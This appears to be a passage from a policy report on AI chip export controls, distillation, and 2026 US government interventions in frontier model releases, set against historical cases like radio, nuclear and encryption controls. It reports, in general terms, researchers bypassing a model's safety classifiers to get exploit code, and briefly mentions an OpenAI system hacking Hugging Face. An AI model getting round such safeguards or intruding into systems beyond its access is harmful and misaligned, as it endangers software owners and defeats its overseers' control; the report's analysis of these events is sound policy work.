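Congress may soon require AI chips to have location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after the indictment of a Supermicro co-founder. The indictment gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By mid-November negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes.

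The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections, statements by companies and electronic location checks. In a location check, a trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. If a smuggler moved a chip from Singapore to Beijing, its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 45 milliseconds, and the smuggler could not shorten that delay.

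The Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The weaker methods are easier to evade. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which may give owners time to hide that chips are missing.

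Chip tracking could reduce the need for broad restrictions, because a government that can find smuggled chips has less reason to cap sales to countries like Portugal. It would also show American officials where the world's AI computing power is, which would make later controls easier to impose, as Volokh's example of gun registration suggests. Tracking could also put customers off, as the Clipper chip did. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking or shutdown features. Nvidia said it did not.

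Another proposal, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. This would tighten control but also spread power more widely, since Congress would share in the decisions. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reports that sources expected the act to be included in the Senate's defence bill.

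### Distillation and the gap with China

A company that is short of chips can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation that was used to make DistilBERT. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Both companies have tightened those limits, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026). Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported. Stopping it would mean monitoring what customers ask and checking who they are, so distillation creates pressure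 to control access to the models themselves.

The best Chinese models are now some months behind the best public American ones. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is probably larger. Supporters of the controls can argue that there would be no gap without the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had only about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, even counting the smuggled chips. With its money and engineers, China would surely have bought more if it could.

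Black-market prices give a rough idea of how long the controls delay evaders. In one case in Epoch AI's database, smugglers resold $50 million of chips for $103 million. By the delay formula used earlier, doubling an evader's costs adds about seven and a half months if the cost of a capability falls threefold a year, and less than four months if it falls tenfold. These delays are close to the gap people observe, though the formula ignores how hard it is to smuggle enough chips for the largest training runs.

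The gap between American and Chinese developers also narrowed while the controls were in force. In 2023 Chinese developers needed roughly a year or more to match OpenAI's GPT-4. One US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason they have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies by only months, and they have given China a strong reason to build a chip industry that the United States cannot cut off.

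### China's controls

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" fairly describes a law that governs whether a Malaysian data centre may serve a Chinese customer, although China has claimed similar authority over foreign goods that contain its rare earths. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect, but did not resolve their dispute over chips (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

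China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026. They would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but doesn't cover foreigners' use of them through a website or app. It exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

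China's exemption for open-source technology matters most for who holds power, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If China keeps the exemption, people in countries that can't get enough American chips can still download a model only months behind the best. If China narrows it, developers in those countries could need American permission to buy chips and Chinese permission to use the best available model.

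## Frontier AI models in 2026

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since 2022, but until 2026 American companies decided for themselves when to release a new model and who could use it. In June 2026 the government intervened in two of those decisions, once with an order and once with a request. Both restrictions ended within weeks. The government also set up a review process for future models and has kept the rules of that process secret.

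### Mythos for selected partners

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld it from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, offered it to eleven large organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

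The aim was to let defenders repair their software before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have such a model within 6 to 12 months. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, but checking and fixing them took longer than finding them.

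Glasswing also gave one company, Anthropic, a good deal of power. Anthropic decided which banks and software makers got a head start, and some of its partners, such as Google, compete with it in AI. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run the work.

At the end of April, before it had any formal role, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson denied that computing power was a constraint. On June 2, after several weeks of working with the government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. That was about twice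 as many as officials had opposed, so either they had changed their minds or their opposition had little effect.

### The June order and its 90-day draft

Mythos also prompted the executive order that President Trump signed that day. An earlier version, which officials drafted in May, would have given the government 90 days with the most capable models before their release. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it hours beforehand. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly called to object. Politico published the draft on May 22, according to PPC Land.

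In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) writes that twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a new version that cut the review from 90 days to 30. The Next Web had described the 90 days as mandatory testing, but Tillipman writes that the signed order kept the draft's statement that it imposed no licensing requirement. If that is right, the review was already voluntary in the draft, and the lobbying only shortened it.

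The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the full text, which sets out a review in three stages:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", based on a classified test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
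3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will have early access.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, not before the public does. Just Security notes that some news reports missed this, and that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access. A developer and the government could in theory agree never to release the model more widely. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner. Within a day, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach the agencies "proactively" and position themselves for selection.

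The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had already been testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 under publicly announced agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The order instead gave the main decision to an intelligence agency, with a threshold that outsiders can't see. Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The order gives developers no right to see the government's assessment of their model or to challenge it in court.

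### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, before the agencies had designed the voluntary framework. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only a small number of Glasswing partners could use, but much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. When a request about cybersecurity or biology triggered the classifiers, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

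Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too. This annoyed programmers, but it meant that a user who got slightly past the limit would probably reach only harmless material. Before the release, Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organizations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

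Amazon researchers then found a much narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify flaws in some software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 Anthropic received an export control directive covering both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The directive therefore covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so Americans lost access too.

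In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the American law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. With such checks, a company could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans, which would make the order less disruptive and so easier for a government to issue.

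Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done after the bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same demonstration, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used one of the others.

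Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government both had the original report, so they could check the comparison. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Officials may still have had a good reason to act quickly. The bypass became known within three days of the release, and the underlying model was better at hacking than any other. If Amazon's method had led to a more general one, waiting for a full investigation could have been dangerous.

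However, the government explained very little. Anthropic says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Without a written explanation, Anthropic can't easily fix or contest the problem. The bypass also doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, since Anthropic had already chosen to give that model's users more access to its hacking abilities. Officials may have worried about the foreign organizations among those users.

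On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked ordinary programming requests more often.

Anthropic also committed to giving the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, reporting serious bypasses quickly, and contributing staff and computing power to joint research. Some of this continued work it was already doing. Anthropic does not say whether the government made these commitments a condition for lifting the controls.

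Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft considers how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily people could learn the method. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would give the government a clearer basis for deciding when to intervene, though the companies drafting it would benefit from a lenient one.

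Anthropic objected to the directive but said government officials should be able to block a release under a transparent and fair process set out in law.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day some organizations regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned to release the model to everyone.

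Altman reportedly told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* attributes this to the news site The Information, which also named two White House offices that had raised concerns. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI's public statement was milder because it described sharing a list of customers, which a company can do without seeking approval for them.

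On July 8, twelve days after the limited preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

The White House denied reports in July that it was choosing who got access to frontier models. That denial is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which a set of American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 only after the government approved. The evidence that officials approved individual OpenAI customers comes from a report of what Altman told his staff.

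### A secret framework and a public accord

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. On September 9, a group of policy advocates urged Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

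Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the test questions could tailor a model to them and avoid designation. Tillipman accepts this, but argues that companies, Congress and the courts should still be able to understand the standard and have a way to challenge a designation.

On September 29, Trump signed a separate accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Each company agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that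 nobody announced a way to enforce it.

The accord had no deadlines at first. The administration created an AI task force, which adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By December 31, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. The companies must have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold the board reviews by then too. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

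The accord mostly addresses a different danger from the June restrictions, which were meant to stop people from misusing models. Its controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in "unexpected ways", a White House phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That danger had become more urgent after an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The accord adds oversight without restricting access, because an auditor checks whether a company can control its own model and doesn't decide who else may use it. However, the accord doesn't replace the secret framework.

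### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner argues in an article for the Center for American Progress that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, also called it de facto licensing. However, Ball was joining OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in how the government reviews models.

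Whether the arrangement was really voluntary depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. OpenAI could legally have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor's newest models off the market. Conner thinks OpenAI must have taken note. That is plausible, although OpenAI might have agreed anyway, to stay on good terms with officials who were still designing the framework.

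AI developers that refuse government reviews could lose sales even if the government never threatens them. Tillipman points out that the leading developers all want to sell more to the government, which can favour suppliers that take part in its reviews. An agency might first score those suppliers higher when comparing bids, and later refuse bids from anyone else. Contractors could then pass the requirement on to the AI companies that supply them, including some with no government contracts of their own.

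Something similar happened with FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services. It began as guidance on how agencies should approve such services, but soon became a practical requirement for selling them to the government. Congress later wrote it into law.

This shows how the framework could become compulsory, but not that it already has. OpenAI said within days of the order that it would comply, and Anthropic praised the order, so their responses don't show what would happen to a company that refused. The June 12 directive doesn't look like a punishment for refusing a review, because the framework didn't exist yet and Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Conner has stronger evidence that officials used their power without clear public rules than that they used it to punish companies for not complying.

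#### A quarrel with one company

The directive may also have been related to an older dispute. Anthropic had refused to give the military unconditional use of its software, and the two sides had only recently begun to repair relations when the White House objected to expanding Glasswing, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The government had labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, but a court had temporarily blocked both measures.

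Officials with a grudge would have had a motive to treat a minor bypass as an emergency, which could explain why they gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI only a request. However, Fable 5 was already available to hundreds of millions of people, while OpenAI hadn't yet launched GPT-5.6, so officials could ask it to wait. The dispute might explain why the government treated Anthropic so harshly, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also had to delay its launch.

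#### An alliance of government and big companies

Before the directive, Just Security warned about joint control by the White House and the leading companies, and some later events fit that warning. The order called for agencies to design the framework with developers, and the biggest companies got to read it. In September, six big companies signed the accord with the president.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 fits the theory less well, because it took a leading company's newest product off the market. The theory could still explain it, since an alliance can punish a disobedient member, and Just Security described chokepoints as a way to reward allies and punish enemies. But if the theory can explain both cooperation with the big companies and attacks on them, neither is strong evidence for it. Better evidence would be a small developer that couldn't release a model or get early access because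 it lacked connections. The known restrictions in June affected Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers.

Smaller companies could still suffer later if participation became a condition for government contracts. The cost of auditors, security staff and weeks of testing would then burden start-ups most, as in Peltzman's examples.

#### An emergency that ended

The directive lasted 18 days, and OpenAI received approval for a broad launch after 12 days, so mandatory controls have loosened as well as tightened. In October, Anthropic expanded a programme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards. Many more organizations can now apply for this access than took part in Glasswing in April.

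Some effects remain, as Higgs's ratchet would suggest. Anthropic still has its new commitments, the order is in force, and the framework is secret. Developers have also seen that the government can withdraw a commercial model on a few hours' notice or less.

#### A return to self-policing

By the end of September, Trump was praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and promising not to limit AI's development. Companies were still holding models back voluntarily. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

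Both are evidence against a steady drift toward government control. But in June the president had also promised not to burden AI companies, ten days before his government withdrew Fable 5. The accord also includes a statement that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, which leaves room for compulsory rules.

The term "de facto licensing" fairly describes the situation in late June, when the government had forced one leading developer to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to delay a launch. It is much less clear whether the term fits the months since, because outsiders can't read the framework or see how officials use it.

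### How many people decided

The main decisions were:

| Date | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations | Anthropic |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 200 organizations, once the new ones met security requirements | Anthropic, after working with the government and others |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | The government barred foreigners, and Anthropic shut out everyone |
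| June 26 | Mythos 5 | Some American organizations | The government approved their access |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| June 30 | Fable 5 | The public, from the next day | The government lifted its controls |
| July 8 | GPT-5.6 | The public, once OpenAI launched it | OpenAI, after government approval |

In the spring, a customer that Anthropic turned away could hope that OpenAI or Google would soon offer something similar. In late June, the same government could hold back both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies kept some control, because officials hadn't forced anyone to release a model. But separate decisions by competing companies now depended on one government's approval, which meets this report's definition of power centralization. This lasted for a few weeks at the frontier of American AI, and outsiders can't tell how much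 of it remains.

The bypass was the immediate cause of the June 12 directive. The 90-day draft, the June order and the White House's objection to expanding Glasswing all came before it, and no known bypass explains the request to OpenAI. Officials were mainly responding to how well the new models could hack. Critics can point to one clear case in which circumvention led to tighter control, but much of the government's involvement would probably have happened without it.

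The restrictions did not stop companies from releasing open-weight models. The June order's disclaimer covers the publication and distribution of models, and American export controls generally don't apply to technology that anyone can already download. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, The Next Web reported. Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1, according to The Rundown AI.

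Anthropic warned in June that rivals might release models as capable as Mythos without safeguards against misuse. It expected them to need 6 to 12 months, and the first six ended on December 2. If one of those models is open-weight, the government won't be able to withdraw that model, as it did Fable 5. The government could rely on the repairs that defenders have made since April, or try to stop developers from publishing such models.

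## What the cases share and where they differ

Congress is already discussing a power to stop developers from publishing dangerous AI models, and Senate negotiators want the federal government to have it, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Most of the other cases also included a comparably drastic proposal.

| Case | Chokepoint | Main circumvention | Strongest demand | What governments adopted | Did control end in fewer hands? |
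|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and telephone | Frequencies and telephone lines | Pirate stations, unlicensed CB, forbidden attachments | A Navy monopoly on radio | Station licences, and later equipment standards for CB and telephones | Slightly fewer American broadcasters in 1928, but more hands elsewhere |
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Spying, secret programmes, the Khan network | A world authority owning all dangerous plants | A treaty, inspections and export rules | No. Nine countries have the bomb instead of one, though five have legal privileges |
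| Encryption | Software exports | Copying, printed code, foreign products | A ban on products without police access | Export limits, mostly lifted by 2000 | No |
| Chemical weapons and pathogens | Listed chemicals, laboratories, DNA suppliers | Hidden stocks, disguised orders | Compulsory DNA screening worldwide | Inspections, registration and voluntary screening | Not in chemistry, but fewer laboratories hold dangerous germs |
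| AI chips | A few designers and factories | Smuggling, redesigned chips, rented chips | A licensing system for the whole world | That system, withdrawn before it applied, and lasting limits on China | Partly. Washington decides on many sales that companies used to decide alone |
| Frontier AI models | Access through the developer | Bypassing safeguards | A power to block unsafe models | An 18-day directive and a secret voluntary review | Yes for a few weeks, unclear since |

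None of these restrictions has grown into a lasting monopoly. The more exclusive arrangements, such as AT&T's, were there from the beginning.

### Scarcity and falling costs

Scarcity may help a government keep its controls on a chokepoint narrow, but it doesn't guarantee it. Nuclear inspectors still concentrate on the same two materials after 80 years. AI chips are also scarce and physical, but the American rules on them grew from a short list of chips into a worldwide licensing system in 27 months.

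The nuclear evidence is also weaker than it looks. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that even developing countries may now be technically able to build basic enrichment centrifuges, a 1960s technology. Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). If that is right, scarcity explains only part of why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many others could probably build them but don't want them or fear the consequences of trying.

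According to the drift argument, governments will widen a limit as the technology gets cheaper. The rule on renting chips fits this pattern. But the American government stopped licensing CB radio users when the sets became cheap and popular, and it gave up most of its encryption controls once strong software was free everywhere. Cheap technology makes a limit hard to keep unchanged, but a government can drop the limit instead of widening it. That is easier when the possible harm is minor, such as a noisy radio channel, than when it is as serious as an epidemic.

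### Why computing power is not like uranium

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years. One reason is that physics sets the amount of material a bomb needs. The computing power needed for a given AI capability is not fixed in this way, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the uranium needed for a bomb fell at even the slowest of these rates, a bomb that needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235 today would need about 100 grams in five years.

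Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips. If the number of chips needed for a training run of the same length fell threefold a year, one chip would be enough after about eight years. At 60-fold a year, it would take a little over two years. *The Closing Window* concludes that control would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough.

People can also copy a trained model, which they can't do with enriched uranium, or build on one that someone else trained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with some extra training, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. Distillation saves computing power too. People can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, for example by writing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this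 can produce frontier capabilities with no additional training, so a limit on training wouldn't cover it.

The last difference is that the level of enrichment gives inspectors a rough measure of danger, while chips offer no such measure because the same chip can help design a drug or a virus. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that officials keep focusing on computing power because it suits the export controls they already know how to enforce. They therefore count computing power instead of addressing the harder question of which uses of AI are dangerous.

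Supporters of controls reply that computing power doesn't have to be exactly like uranium for controls to work. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes their case that computing power can be detected, withheld and measured, and that a handful of firms control the supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training to uranium enrichment because both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. One of its examples is a 960-megawatt Amazon data centre campus next to a nuclear power station. Nobody could hide a site that size, but a server with eight H100 chips is harder to detect because it uses only about as much power as an electric shower.

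Limits on chips might also slow the erosion, since researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tested this by estimating how much computing power went into the innovations behind two leading open models. Even a cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of those innovations, which is discouraging for supporters of controls.

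The reply works for frontier targets as long as the best models need enormous data centres, but it works much less well for fixed-capability targets. The supply chain may also become less concentrated. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies could eventually reproduce the parts they now lack.

### Who the limit hurts

A limit should be easier to defeat if it hurts many legitimate users who can organize. Encryption is the best example, since software companies, banks and civil liberties groups all wanted the controls removed. The limits on American broadcasting in the 1920s survived. The best-organized users were established stations, which could gain from keeping others off the air, while the nonprofit stations that lost out had little influence. CB radio users were barely organized but still defeated the rules by ignoring them.

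Organized industries don't always keep the regulations that protect them from competition. *The Politics of Deregulation*, by Derthick and Quirk, asks why the US government opened airlines, trucking and telephone service to competition between 1975 and 1980, even though companies and labour unions in these industries had fought hard to keep their protection and most political scientists thought reform very unlikely. According to Notice & Comment's *Remembering Martha Derthick & The Politics of Ideas*, the book's answer is that ideas mattered as well as interests, and that elite opinion had converged on reform.

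Several circumstances helped deregulation. Inflation was in double digits, and politicians of both parties liked a policy that promised lower prices, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Ideological Origins of Deregulation*. A Hoover Institution article on the airlines adds that the reformers had proposals ready, some of the regulator's staff disagreed with its policy, and the defenders of regulation split.

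Airline deregulation is strong evidence that a protected industry can lose its protection, but weaker evidence about safety controls. Almost all economists thought the old rules on fares and routes were inefficient, whereas AI experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Congress also kept the licensing of pilots and aircraft when it let airlines choose their own routes.

### Courts and published standards

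Courts helped loosen control of telephones and encryption. In radio, however, the government's defeat in the Zenith case led Congress to pass a stronger law within a year. Officials lifted the June 2026 restrictions on AI models without any involvement from the courts.

Power in the United States is also divided between the federal government and the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, leaving only the federal government to regulate AI and giving it a stronger power.

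The telephone case is the strongest argument for a published standard, because a manufacturer whose design passed the tests no longer needed AT&T's approval. The chip rules also set a precise published standard, but Nvidia designed new chips to fall just within it. The telephone tests measured the harm itself, such as a dangerous voltage, whereas a chip's performance score is only a rough guide to what its owner might do.

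Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, similarly found that simple, complete bans on weapons have usually lasted longer than complicated rules about when a weapon is allowed. For new technologies, though, they recommend defining a ban by a weapon's intended purpose, as in the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, because technical details soon go out of date. A rule about intent is harder to evade, but someone has to judge intent, which brings back some of the discretion that a standard was supposed to remove.

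### Shocks and rivals

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the clearest example of a shock that led to tighter control. The following year, Congress required every laboratory with listed germs to register. The sarin attacks in Syria killed far more people, but governments responded with better investigations and did not change the rules for chemical companies. The shock of 1970s inflation helped to loosen control. A frightening event makes governments more willing to act, but what they do seems to depend on which proposals are available and whom they blame.

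Rivalry between states has driven much of the escalation over AI chips, because the United States wants to stay ahead of China. Rivalry also makes a worldwide monopoly harder to create. The Soviet Union would not accept the Baruch Plan, and in 2025 China's threat to restrict rare earths led the United States to suspend one of its rules.

Scharre and Lamberth think that whether states want to control a weapon depends most on its military value, and that control is easier when fewer states have to agree. Trager goes further, arguing that arms control generally doesn't happen when it would limit the powerful. But a small group of authorized holders has good reason to police everyone else. The nuclear treaty works roughly this way. The chemical treaty is an exception, since the United States and Russia both destroyed their own enormous stockpiles. If advanced AI turns out to be as valuable as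 its developers expect, the nuclear arrangement is the more likely model.

### Do governments give powers back?

In *And Yet It Grows* (2017), Bjørnskov and Rode tested Higgs's ratchet using data from 68 countries between 1975 and 2010. Economic crises led to bigger government and more regulation mainly under left-wing governments. Later governments, including right-wing ones, did not reverse the increases, and government seemed to shrink only during long periods of economic growth. This supports Higgs, although earlier results were mixed. But the test covered economic policy, and a country can spend more on pensions without restricting who may own a technology.

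Emergency powers are a closer comparison. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* cites research by Lührmann and Rooney showing that leaders often keep emergency measures after the situation improves. Its examples include Hungary, where in March 2020 parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely. Parliament ended those powers that June but also created a new kind of health emergency that the government could declare.

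Government agencies, by contrast, close more often than people think. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted 426 American agencies from 1946 to 1997 and found that 251 of them, or 59%, had closed. A change of party in Congress or the White House was one of the main causes. An older study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 American agencies had closed, about 6%. Lewis points out that Kaufman left out agencies that were both created and abolished between 1923 and 1973, which made agencies look more durable than they were.

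Closing an agency doesn't necessarily end its powers. Lewis notes that its functions usually move to another agency, and that the federal government rarely gives up authority once a law has created it. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) looked at 26 major international organizations that had closed and found that other institutions took over at least some of the functions or assets of 21 of them.

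*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) looked at programmes instead of agencies and found that changes and closures were common. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* gives the rates for 2,059 federal programmes. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending, including a 1% chance of outright termination. At those rates, roughly a third or more would change or end within a decade, but only about 10% would be terminated. After about ten years, programmes became harder to change, partly because interest groups had formed around them. American controls on AI chips are four years old, so if they follow this pattern, they will be easier to undo before 2032 than after.

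Arms control treaties have often been less durable. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. Several treaties that limited the great powers' own arsenals, including New START, have since collapsed or expired, while the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, which mainly limits other countries, is still in force.

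### Early monopolies and failed demands

Several of these cases, including American atomic energy, the BBC and AT&T, began with a monopoly instead of ending with one. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* suggests this is partly because governments take radical proposals more seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. Exclusion is also easier at first because few people already have access that they would lose. Anthropic could limit Mythos to about 50 organizations in April 2026 because nobody else had used it.

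Demands for control have also escalated much more often than the controls themselves. None of the six strongest demands in the table is in force today. Congress refused the Navy its monopoly, and the worldwide chip rule was dropped before companies had to comply. This is partly because the table records the strongest demands, and the most extreme proposal in any debate is likely to fail. More moderate demands often succeeded, including the 1927 radio law, stricter nuclear inspections and the November 2026 rule on rented chips. Critics are right to expect pressure for more control after a leak, but the most extreme proposal is a poor guide to what governments will adopt.

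### If there is no second try

Someone who believes in drift can accept all these retreats and still worry. Encryption is still on a control list, the commerce secretary can add countries to the chip rules, and the legal authority behind the June 2026 directive remains. The next government to face a frightening bypass can build on these powers.

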